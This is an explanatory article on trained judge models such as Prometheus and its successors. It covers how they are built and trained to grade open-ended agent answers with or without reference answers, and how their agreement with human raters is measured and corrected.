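# Judge models such as Prometheus: scoring open-ended agent answers without reference answers

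## What is a judge model, and what is a reference answer?

A judge model is a language model trained to grade text from other language models. It reads a question, an answer and usually a written scoring guide, then returns a grade, often with an explanation. The best-known open examples, which anyone can download and run, are Prometheus (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023, *PROMETHEUS*) and its successor, Prometheus 2 (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024, *PROMETHEUS 2*). *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers rely on model-written grades to compare systems, filter training data and reward models during training. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect the models trained using its grades.

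Suppose a traveller planning two weeks by train asks whether to buy a national rail pass or a cheaper regional pass that leaves out one city on the route. The question goes to an agent, which is a language model that takes several steps and uses tools, such as web search, before it answers. The agent looks up both prices, checks which lines each pass covers, and finds that the fast trains charge extra for seats. It then writes three paragraphs, ending with the advice to buy the regional pass plus a single ticket to the missing city. The record of the agent's searches and their results is its trajectory. The three paragraphs are an open-ended answer, because a good answer could be worded in many ways.

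The simplest automatic check, exact match, compares the answer with a stored string. That works for "Paris" but not for three paragraphs. Word-overlap metrics give credit for partial matches. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the answer's words and short word sequences also occur in a stored text. ROUGE, used mostly for summaries, measures how much of the stored text appears in the answer. Suppose the stored text is "Buy the regional pass because it costs less for this trip", which has eleven words. An answer that only changes "regional" to "national" gives the wrong advice but contains ten of the eleven words, or 91%. The answer "A local pass plus one single ticket is the cheapest choice" gives the right advice but contains only two ("the" and "pass"), or 18%. Kim and colleagues (2024) criticize such metrics for failing good answers that differ from the stored one. The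 metrics also can't be used without a stored text.

A person who knows the railways could grade the answer properly, but would have to open the fare pages and redo much of the agent's work. You et al. describe human grading as slow, costly and inconsistent between graders, and say these problems are worst when grading has to run continuously during training or across a large public leaderboard. For example, one grader may reward the saving while another marks the answer down for making the traveller buy two tickets. If sixteen models each answered a thousand questions, one person grading all 16,000 answers at ten minutes each would need about 2,700 hours.

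### What the grader receives

Researchers turned to language models for grading because these models can follow written grading instructions and disregard differences in wording. Anyone can prompt a general model, such as GPT-4 or one of its successors, to act as a judge, but "judge model" here means a model with extra training for grading.

Such a grader gets its standard mostly from a rubric, which is a written criterion with a description of what earns each score. For the rail passes, the criterion might be "Does the answer help this traveller choose?" An answer that recommends nothing would score 1, one that compares prices but omits coverage would score 3, and one that weighs price, coverage and seat fees for this route and then makes a clear recommendation would score 5.

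A reference answer is an answer that someone knows or assumes to be correct, given to the judge for comparison. In this example, it might be a page from a ticket clerk who worked out the same trip. In the Prometheus format, it is an answer that would earn a 5. Kim and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that a reference answer lets the judge look for what the two texts have in common instead of solving the task itself. With the clerk's page, the judge can check that both texts recommend the regional pass at the same price without having to supply the correct price itself. Grading from the question and the answer alone, usually with a rubric, is called reference-free grading, and the resulting loss of accuracy has to be measured.

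Grades come in two forms. Direct assessment gives one answer a score by itself, here from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues write it as a function:

f(i, r, a, e) → (v, s), with s in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

The inputs are the instruction i, the response r, the reference answer a and the rubric e. The outputs are a written comment v and the score s. Reference-free grading is the same function with a struck out. Pairwise ranking means choosing the better of two answers:

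f(i, r_m, r_n, a, e) → (v, s), with s in {m, n}

In pairwise ranking, if a second agent recommends the national pass, the judge reads both recommendations and picks the better one. The rubric contains only the criterion, since there are no scores to describe. The 2023 paper calls direct assessment harder, because the judge has no second answer to compare against, but also more practical, because nobody has to supply one. A weakness of pairwise ranking is that the judge still picks a winner when both agents have misread the fare table.

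All four direct-assessment benchmarks in the 2024 paper supplied a reference answer, while the three pairwise benchmarks with human verdicts did not. The main results for 1-to-5 scoring therefore apply to a judge that was given a reference answer.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If the railway raised the price of the regional pass in March and the judge's cutoff was the previous autumn, the judge could have learned only the old price in training. Unaided, it may mark an agent wrong for correctly reporting the new price. "Which pass is cheaper?" is a time-dependent question, meaning that its correct answer depends on when it is asked or the date it concerns.

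### Why train a judge when GPT-4 could already grade?

By 2023 many researchers were using GPT-4 to grade answers against custom rubrics. Kim and colleagues objected to this on three grounds. GPT-4's weights were closed, so outsiders could not study how it graded, and the fairness of an evaluation depended on a company with commercial interests. Its versions changed outside the user's control, so a score might not be reproducible a few months later. Grading was also expensive, and evaluating four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000.

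The Prometheus researchers trained their own judges on examples written by GPT-4 because prompted open general models had fallen short. In early trials, even the largest open model, with 70 billion parameters, could not match the closed models on custom rubrics. The 2024 paper adds that models without training on grading data often failed to produce a score in a readable format. To compare them fairly, the researchers re-ran them until they produced one.

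These are arguments of 2023, and they have aged unevenly.

The point about versions has held up best, though in a changed form. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version to follow on 23 October. The page lists the November 2023 version, which the Prometheus 2 tests used for comparison, under both dates. Both have passed, so nobody can now rerun those GPT-4 grades through the ordinary interface. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, but the dates in its own November list give GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Researchers who have a judge model's weights on their own disk can keep running it without a shutdown date.

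Capable open models are no longer scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its capability index, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.8 and the open Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. The lag is longer for some skills, at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for a test of visual reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. These figures don't measure grading, but they suggest that open models are strong enough to try as judges. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of what language models know, used a locally hosted open general model, Gemma 4 26B, as its judge.

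A judge model's size still matters, however. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested open judge models of several sizes on customer-service material. In one family, average agreement with a much stronger model's verdicts fell from 0.45 at 27 billion parameters to 0.18 at 9 billion, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures do not show how closely either size would agree with people.

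Prices have fallen the most. The 2023 estimate for grading 16 models on 1,000 items comes to at least 12 cents for each of the 16,000 gradings. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured fees per 1,000 gradings of $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, a large general model, $0.39 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and $0.044 for JEV, a commercial service that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. At those rates, the 2023 job would cost about $195, $6 and 70 cents respectively. This comparison somewhat overstates the drop, because a Prometheus-style grade includes a written comment and none of these graders wrote one, but prices have clearly fallen. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

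Specialised graders can still cost less than general models, although some general models are now cheap too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares low-priced general models with JEV and with Decider, an open-weight model from Perplexity. Both are "decision models", which pick from a fixed set of permitted answers and write no text, so they can't provide the written comments that were part of the point of Prometheus. The general models cost 16 to 357 times as much. Decider's listed price is two cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

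Many researchers still use closed models. Of the 130 healthcare studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) could classify, 54.6% used only closed models as judges, 20% used only open ones, and the rest used both.

### Why agents' answers so often come without a reference

Writing a reference answer for every question would save the judge a lot of work, but it quickly becomes difficult with agents.

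The rail-pass question has several good answers, including the regional pass with an extra ticket, the national pass for a traveller who may change plans, and separate tickets, which would beat both on some routes. As Li and colleagues note, an open-ended response often has no single reference to match. A judge that applies the clerk's page literally could mark down a sound case for the national pass. Several references help a little, but somebody has to think of the alternatives in advance, and a capable agent may find one that nobody listed. A rubric handles variety better because it can require a recommendation that fits the route without fixing which one, but it cannot supply the fares.

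Someone also has to write the reference, and for the questions people give to agents, that person needs specialist knowledge, of fare rules in this case and of drug interactions or tax law in others. This work resembles the human grading that the judge was supposed to replace, although one reference can be used for every model that answers the question. The Prometheus team avoided this work by having GPT-4 write the references, both for the training data and for some of the tests. That is reasonable when the rubric is about tone or clarity, but much riskier when it is about the price of a rail pass, because the reference inherits the writing model's mistakes and knowledge cutoff, and the judge has been told to treat it as a perfect answer. Outside a benchmark, there is often no chance to write a reference, since the traveller's question is new and the reply goes out within minutes.

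The facts behind a reference answer also change. You et al. give the examples of a drug dosage that has to match current prescribing information and a recommendation that has to follow updated clinical guidelines. A judge limited to the text it is given may lack what it needs to check either. Fares change more often than guidelines do. A reference page that a clerk wrote in February, correct at the time, would count against an agent that found the March price, and could mislead a judge more than having no reference answer would. To keep the page correct, the clerk would have to check the fare tables again after every change, for every question in the set.

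## How was Prometheus trained to grade?

Kim and colleagues made the first Prometheus in 2023 by fine-tuning the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, an open general model from Meta. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case 100,000 examples of grading. GPT-4 wrote the questions, the answers, the grading comments and nearly all the rubrics. No person graded the answers, and each answer's score is the one the researchers had told GPT-4 to aim for when writing it.

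### The Feedback Collection

The researchers started their dataset, the Feedback Collection, with 50 rubrics that they wrote by hand, each on a quality they thought important in a model's answers. To expand the set to 1,000, they showed GPT-4 four of these rubrics at random and asked it to write another. They also had it reword the new rubrics, so that the judge would learn to recognise the same criterion in different words. They ran this cycle ten times. Many of the criteria are narrow, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss.

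GPT-4 then wrote 20 user requests for each rubric, 20,000 in total, and a reference answer for each request. Each request had to call for the quality in the rubric without revealing the rubric itself. Each reference answer was meant to earn a 5 and look like the normal output of a well-prompted GPT-4. Prometheus therefore learned what a perfect answer looks like from GPT-4's own writing style.

The last step produced the answers to grade. The researchers gave GPT-4 the instruction, the rubric, the reference and a score from 1 to 5, and asked for "a response that would get a score of" that number. In the same call, GPT-4 wrote a comment explaining why the answer deserved the score. Repeating this for all five scores on each of 20,000 instructions gave 100,000 answers with comments. The researchers had first tried generating every part of an example in one call, but the answers for different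 scores were too similar. They got better results by generating the instruction and reference in one call and the answer and comment in another.

The researchers balanced the training data by score and by length. Each score has exactly 20,000 answers, because a judge that sees mostly 5s in training can do well by guessing 5. FLASK, an older set of graded answers from ordinary models, had so many 5s that the researchers had to rebalance it before training a comparison model on it. Length mattered because GPT-4 might otherwise write short bad answers and long good ones, and the judge could learn to score by length. The prompt therefore set the number of sentences to match the reference answer, and most answers came out near 200 tokens whatever their score. This keeps the training data from teaching a preference for long answers, though the base model may already have one. The researchers saw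 no such preference in Prometheus on two test sets, but neither set contained deliberately padded answers.

Prometheus's training labels can be wrong. If GPT-4 aims for a 2 but writes an answer that deserves a 3, the example is still labeled 2, and no later step corrects it. The Feedback Bench, a test set made the same way, gives some idea of how often this happens. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the test set's answers, aiming for a set score each time. When the same version later graded answers under rubrics absent from the training data, its scores had a correlation of 0.743 with the scores it had aimed for, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus reached 0.860, presumably because it had learned what GPT-4's deliberate 2s and 3s look like. Kim and colleagues also say that a judge trained on such data should naturally beat GPT-4 on more of it. A high score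 on the Feedback Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade answers from other sources.

The large number of rubrics seems to have helped. The researchers also trained the same 13-billion-parameter base model on 30,000 FLASK examples, which use only 12 general rubrics, such as factuality and readability. On Vicuna Bench, a set of chat questions from outside the Prometheus recipe, this model's scores had a correlation of 0.307 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.466 for Prometheus. On FLASK's own test questions, the 12-rubric model did better, with a correlation of 0.517 compared with 0.467 for Prometheus. Someone who needs only a dozen rubrics may get better results by training on those.

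### What the judge reads and writes

Prometheus was trained for direct assessment, in which it receives an instruction, a response, a reference answer and a rubric, and writes a comment and a score. The prompt follows a fixed order, starting with a short task description that includes a request for feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". Next come the instruction, the response, the reference answer, labelled as a 5, and the rubric, which gives the criterion and then a line for each score. The prompt ends with the heading "Feedback", after which the judge writes its comment, the word RESULT in square brackets, and a whole number from 1 to 5. The bracketed word lets a program find the score, and the researchers report that the judge's output tended to degenerate without it.

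Training uses the ordinary objective for language models. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of GPT-4's comment, the marker and the score, then training lowers

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training makes each token of the comment and score more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt's tokens do not count towards L. When the researchers did count them, the judge graded badly.

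The comment comes before the score because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The score can therefore draw on the faults named in the comment, whereas a comment written after the score could only justify it. Kim and colleagues compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter version on scores without comments, its correlation with the labels fell from 0.847 to 0.673 on new rubrics from the Feedback Bench, but only from 0.457 to 0.413 on Vicuna Bench. Leaving out the rubric instead lowered the Vicuna Bench correlation more, to 0.355. Oddly, Prometheus learns to reason towards a score by imitating comments that GPT-4 wrote when it already had the score.

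To see a grading from start to finish, take the traveller's rail-pass question with an invented rubric. The criterion is "Does the answer warn the traveller about costs on top of the price of the pass?", and the five descriptions are:

- Score 1: mentions no extra costs.
- Score 2: hints at extra costs without naming any.
- Score 3: names extra costs but gives no amounts.
- Score 4: names the main extra costs and gives some of the amounts.
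- Score 5: names every extra cost with its amount and works out the total.

In the reference answer, the regional pass costs €180, the single ticket to the missing city €25 and three seat reservations €10 each, for a total of €235. The national pass costs €260, or €290 with reservations. The agent's answer recommends the regional pass at €180 and mentions that the missing city needs a separate ticket and that fast trains require a reservation.

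A good judge might write that the answer names both extra costs on this route but gives no price for either, so the traveller cannot see that the trip will really cost €235. It would then write the marker and a 3. The €235 figure is not in the agent's answer, so the judge can give it only because it is in the reference. By the time the judge reaches the score, its comment already contains the words "no price for either", which closely match the description of a 3 and make that number the likely next token.

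The agent recommended the right pass, but that earns no credit under this rubric. An answer that listed every fee and then recommended the more expensive pass could score 5. A user who cares about both the fees and the advice needs either two rubrics, each graded separately, or one rubric that covers both.

Anyone running the judge should copy the prompt exactly. The templates in the appendix of the Prometheus 2 paper leave out the reference answer. The model card on the project's account (prometheus-eval) on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, includes it and lists it as one of four required inputs. The researchers also generated the judge's text with some randomness, because the first Prometheus produced no meaningful comments without it. The same answer can therefore get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next.

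The instruction, answer, reference, rubric and comment together have to fit into 4,096 tokens, or very roughly 3,000 English words, the maximum length in training for both generations of Prometheus. Kim and colleagues considered adding more material, such as background knowledge or an example of an answer that deserves a 1, but did not try it for lack of room. An agent's three paragraphs about rail passes fit easily, but the fare pages it read to write them probably would not.

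### Prometheus 2 and the merging of two judges

The first Prometheus could only score one answer at a time. To compare two answers, a user had to score each separately and compare the scores. Ties were common enough that the researchers repeated the scoring until one answer won. For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues wanted a single judge that could both score individual answers (direct assessment) and pick the better of two (pairwise ranking).

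They built the pairwise training data, the Preference Collection, from the Feedback Collection. Five answers to an instruction make ten possible pairs, so 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 pairs. The answer with the higher target score counts as the better one, so every mislabelled answer carries over into four pairs. Only the comments were new, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote them. The researchers told it which answer had won and asked it to explain why by comparing the two. It had to give the verdict last and never mention the reference answer, so that the comment would read like reasoning that arrives at a verdict. Five annotators checked 200 of these comments. They found that 99.5% fitted the verdict and 98.5% suited the criterion, and in 88% of cases they preferred the new comment to the two old single-answer comments placed side by side. They did not check whether the winning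 answer was really better.

The obvious next step was to train one model on both datasets, which is called joint training. The researchers instead trained two judges from the same base model, one on each dataset, and then merged them. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Since both judges started from the same base, each number in one has a counterpart in the other, and linear merging takes a weighted average of every pair:

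θ = αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p

Here θ_d stands for the weights of the direct-assessment judge, θ_p for those of the pairwise judge, and α for the share given to direct assessment. If α is 0.5, a weight that is 0.30 in one judge and 0.50 in the other becomes 0.40 in the merged model. The merged model is the same size as each original and needs no further training.

The researchers tried this with two open base models from the company Mistral, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The table shows each judge's average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three direct-assessment benchmarks.

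| How the judge was made | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 0.417 | 0.541 |
| Training on direct assessment only | 0.539 | 0.625 |
| Joint training on both datasets | 0.485 | 0.595 |
| Merging two separately trained judges | 0.624 | 0.670 |

Joint training did worse than training on direct assessment alone, so learning the two formats together seems to have interfered with scoring. Merging did better than either. Its average of 0.624 may be slightly too high, because the paper reports one of the three results in that average, FLASK, as 0.659 in one table and 0.617 in another. Using the lower figure gives an average of 0.610, still well above 0.485. Merging also did better on pairwise tests, but for the smaller model it beat joint training by less than half a percentage point.

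The gain from averaging two models likely comes from combining the direct-assessment and pairwise formats, at least for this base model. Combining models often cancels out some of their individual errors, an effect known as ensembling, so any two judges might have given the same gain. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained pairs of 7-billion-parameter judges on the same format with different random starting points, and merged each pair. The merged direct-assessment judge averaged 0.517, a little below the 0.539 of a single one, and merging two pairwise judges brought no gain either. More data cannot explain the gain, since joint training used the same two datasets. The researchers could not say why combining formats works, but their best guess is that scoring and comparing are similar enough for one model to do both and different enough for joint training to cause trouble.

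They also varied α. Scoring was best at 0.5 and pairwise ranking at 0.3, so each format benefited from including some of the other judge. According to the paper's main text, the released 7-billion-parameter model used a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly drops some of the changes that training made to each judge and enlarges the rest before combining them, but the paper's list of settings gives plain averaging with α at 0.5. The choice matters little, as the two methods averaged 0.660 and 0.652 across four direct-assessment benchmarks.

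The finished judge can only give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between A and B. Kim and colleagues call this a drawback. A user may want a scale of 1 to 10, a ranking of five answers or a checklist. A strong general model can produce any of these from a well-written prompt, but an open model trained on one or two formats loses that flexibility.

### How later judge models are trained

*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor, keeps most of the original training method. It reuses the 1,000 original rubrics, which stay in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote new instructions and answers in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, with comments in English. *M-Prometheus* starts from the Qwen2.5 family of open models, and in its experiments the choice of base model affected most results more than the choice of training data did.

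Every example in the Feedback Collection has a reference answer, so a user who leaves it out gives Prometheus a kind of prompt it was not trained on. Pombal and colleagues included reference answers with only half of their new instructions, so M-Prometheus was trained to grade both with and without them.

Prometheus was trained to reproduce GPT-4's long comments, each ending in a one-digit score, so most of the training went into matching GPT-4's wording. Other researchers use reinforcement learning instead of copying a teacher's comments. The model writes its own reasoning and verdict, a rule turns the result into a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

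This requires verdicts that a program can check, which open-ended questions do not usually provide. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, avoids this problem by constructing pairs in which one answer is worse by design. For 17,000 real user requests, a model altered each request slightly and answered the altered version. If the rail-pass question were altered to ask about coach passes, for example, the worse answer would be a fluent answer to the wrong question. Another 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, where the worse answer reaches a wrong result. No human preference data was used to build the set.

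During training, the judge grades each pair of answers several times, reasoning differently each time, and scores 1 for picking the better answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then compares each score with the average for all attempts at that pair. If six of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75, so the right ones score 0.25 above it and the wrong ones 0.75 below. Training makes the reasoning that led to right verdicts more likely and the rest less likely. Whitehouse and colleagues found that the judge learned, without being told how to reason, to list criteria, write its own reference answer and compare both responses with it. That reference answer can only be as current as the judge's own knowledge.

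A variant of the reward deals with position bias, the tendency of a pairwise judge to change its verdict when the two answers swap places. The judge earns the point only if it picks the right answer in both orders. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of flipped verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7% on one benchmark.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores single answers from 0 to 10. The judge scores the two answers in a pair separately and gets a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher score. This training needs only preferences, which are easier to get than labelled scores. However, the reward depends only on the order of the scores, so 8 and 6 earn the same reward as 3 and 1. An 8 from this judge therefore has no fixed meaning, whereas a rubric defines what a 4 from Prometheus means.

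*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also used imitation, but its teacher had to work out each score itself, whereas GPT-4 had written its comments for Prometheus to fit a score it already had. The researchers drew 20,000 examples from a pool of more than 4 million, using existing rubrics where there were any (including those of the Feedback Collection) and generating the others. The teacher, the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, graded each example from the task, the answer and the rubric. The researchers kept only the examples where its score matched the label, about 14,000. This filter also removed the examples that were too hard for DeepSeek-R1, from which a judge might learn most. For a smaller version of the dataset, the researchers also removed examples that a small model graded correctly five times out of five, leaving about 4,000.

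R3 uses the two Prometheus formats and adds true-or-false verdicts, which suit questions such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. It does not take a separate reference answer as input.

Much of the work in 2026 breaks the rubric itself into pieces. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the judge's task as checking one answer against one rubric item at a time. A program then adds up the results, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out:

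r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, cₖ is one criterion, s is the judge's score on that criterion and wₖ is its weight. Suppose the rail-pass rubric gives 3 points for a clear recommendation, 2 for stating the seat fees and 1 for mentioning the missing city. An answer that recommends a pass and mentions the city but omits the fees gets 4 out of 6. The user can see which criterion lost points, but a single score of 3 out of 5 doesn't show this without its comment.

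*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how to train a judge for this kind of grading. Several leading models act as teachers and grade the same answers, and the researchers keep the median grade for each criterion. They then use reinforcement learning to train the judge to reproduce these medians. The judge receives one reward for output in the correct format and another for its content, averaged over the criteria. If a criterion concerns a checkable value, such as the price an answer gives for the regional pass, the judge has to extract that value correctly. Its reasoning is not graded. Using the median protects against a mistake by one teacher, which Prometheus's training could not do because GPT-4 was its only teacher. It doesn't help when most of the teachers make the same mistake, for instance because they all learned last year's fares.

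Several projects also train a model to write the grading criteria. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses one model to write a rubric for each question and a second to compare two answers using that rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the two models in turns, so that neither has to adapt to a model that is changing at the same time. The rubric writer learns to produce rubrics that help the judge pick the preferred answer.

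A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, whatever its comment says, so *EnGRICH* (2026) scores the comment as well as the verdict. One model reads the question and both answers, without seeing the correct verdict, and lists up to five points that a sound comparison should address. A second model, kept fixed during training, reads the judge's comment with the final choice removed and checks how it deals with those points. Each point must rest on evidence in the question or the two answers, which would not reveal the mistake if both agents quoted the same outdated fare.

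## How is a judge's agreement with human raters measured?

To test a judge, researchers ask people to grade a sample of answers, run the judge on the same answers and compare the two sets of grades. They usually report the result as a single number, but agreement between the same two sets can look excellent by one statistic and poor by another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* lists nine measures commonly used in healthcare alone.

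### Scores from 1 to 5

Suppose people score five answers to the rail-pass question 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge never scores a worse answer above a better one, but it matches only two of the five human scores, and its scores are 0.8 points higher on average.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Do the judge's scores rise in a straight line with people's? | 0.94 |
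| Spearman correlation | Does the judge rank the answers as people do? | 0.95 |
| Kendall's tau | Taking the answers two at a time, how often does the judge order them as people do? | 0.89 |
| Percent agreement | How often does the judge give exactly the same score? | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does exact agreement exceed what chance would give? | 0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How small are the disagreements, compared with those between randomly matched scores? | 0.625 |

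Pearson correlation compares how far each score lies from the average of its own set. If hᵢ is the human score for answer i, jᵢ is the judge's, and h̄ and j̄ are the two averages, then

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(jᵢ − j̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(jᵢ − j̄)²)

Here the numerator is 5 and the denominator is √(10 × 2.8), or 5.29, so r is 0.94. Because the formula subtracts the averages, r doesn't reflect how generous the judge is, and it would stay the same if the judge added a point to every score. This is fine for ranking answers, but someone who publishes every answer the judge scores 4 or higher would publish three of these, when the human raters would have approved two.

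Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, with tied answers sharing their average rank. Kendall's tau counts pairs of answers:

τ = (C − D) / √((N − Tₕ)(N − Tⱼ))

Kendall's tau-b is (C − D)/√((N − Tₕ)(N − Tⱼ)), where C is the number of pairs of answers that the judge and the human raters put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and N is the total number of pairs. Tₕ and Tⱼ are the numbers of pairs tied in the human scores and in the judge's scores. For example, five answers make ten pairs. If the human scores have no ties, and the judge orders eight pairs the same way as the human raters and ties the other two, tau-b is 8/√(10 × 8), or about 0.89.

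Correlations also depend on which answers are in the sample. If the example included only the answers that people scored 3, 4 or 5, the Pearson correlation would fall to 0.87, even though the judge is most accurate on these answers. For this reason, *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns against drawing conclusions from agreement within a narrow range of scores.

Percent agreement is simply the share of identical scores. On a five-point scale, researchers often add the share that differ by at most one point, which is 80% here. Cohen's kappa allows for lucky matches:

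κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave each score as often as they actually did, but assigned the scores at random. In the example pₑ is 0.2, so kappa is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.25. This basic form of kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 5 the same as one between 4 and 5. Weighted versions penalise larger gaps more.

Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the gaps into account from the start:

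α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores drawn from the whole pool. When disagreement is measured as the squared difference, Dₒ is 1.2 and Dₑ is 3.2, so alpha is 0.625. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than random, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers alpha to kappa because alpha works with any number of raters, missing grades and different kinds of scale.

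No single figure in the table shows that this judge ranks answers well but scores them too high. *M-GATE* addresses this by reporting alpha, Pearson correlation, exact and within-one agreement, and the average signed difference between judge and human scores. Whether a judge passes can depend on which statistic is used. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with people. Only 27 of those 36 also had a kappa in the range of human raters, whose average kappa with each other was 0.801.

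Researchers sometimes report how well a judge agrees with itself over several runs, but this doesn't measure its agreement with human raters, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score each answer five times. Its scores had an alpha of 0.91 with one another, but their average had a correlation of only 0.67 with human scores.

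A judge that agrees with human raters on scores may not agree with them on pairwise verdicts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats using the open model Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. In 23% of cases, the judge's scores for two answers conflicted with its choice between them, for example because it preferred the answer it had scored lower. A judge used for both scoring and pairwise comparison therefore needs to be compared with human raters separately on each task.

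### Right-or-wrong verdicts

Many evaluations ask only whether an answer is correct. Suppose people check 100 answers from an agent and find 80 correct, and a judge grades the same answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to people | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong, according to people | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 76 + 8 answers, or 84%. This is typical of the 13 healthcare studies in the review, where agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. But a program that passed every answer without reading it would reach 80% here. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12, or 0.728. The judge's kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728), or about 0.41, while the program that passes everything would get 0.

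Sensitivity and specificity show which kinds of mistakes the judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 76/80, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 8/20, or 0.40. This judge rarely rejects correct answers, but it passes more than half of the wrong ones, which users most need it to catch.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. If two raters each pass 95 of 100 answers and fail different ones, they agree on 90, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement because safety evaluations often have such lopsided labels. A low kappa with high raw agreement may mean that the judge is poor, or only that the sample contains too few wrong answers to tell. Collecting more wrong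 answers would help distinguish the two.

The best-known demonstration that judges can have high agreement with people yet give different scores is *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), a study of older models. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges, two of them simple string-matching rules, marked the answers using reference answers. Most judges had high percent agreement with people, but some with more than 90% still gave models scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. Two pass rates on the same set of answers cannot differ by more than the share of disagreements, so the 90% must be an average across models, with lower agreement on some of them. Thakur and colleagues recommend Scott's pi, which is closely related to kappa but computes chance agreement from both raters' pooled verdicts. It separated the judges better than percent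 agreement did. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. Even judges with a pi above 0.80 could give scores up to 5 points away from the human ones.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Anyone who relied on the judge in the example would report that the agent gets 88% of answers right, when the true figure is 80%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra can remove this error. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge passes most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so its pass rate p is

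p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the example's numbers, θ = (0.88 + 0.40 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.28/0.35 = 0.80. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

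The correction is useful for new answers that only the judge has graded. It isn't needed for the labelled answers, because people have already counted the correct ones. Suppose the judge passes 81% of a second agent's answers. The corrected figure is (0.81 + 0.40 − 1)/0.35, or 60%. The two agents' raw pass rates differ by 7 points, but their corrected rates differ by 20. A weak judge makes agents look more alike than they are because it passes so many wrong answers from both.

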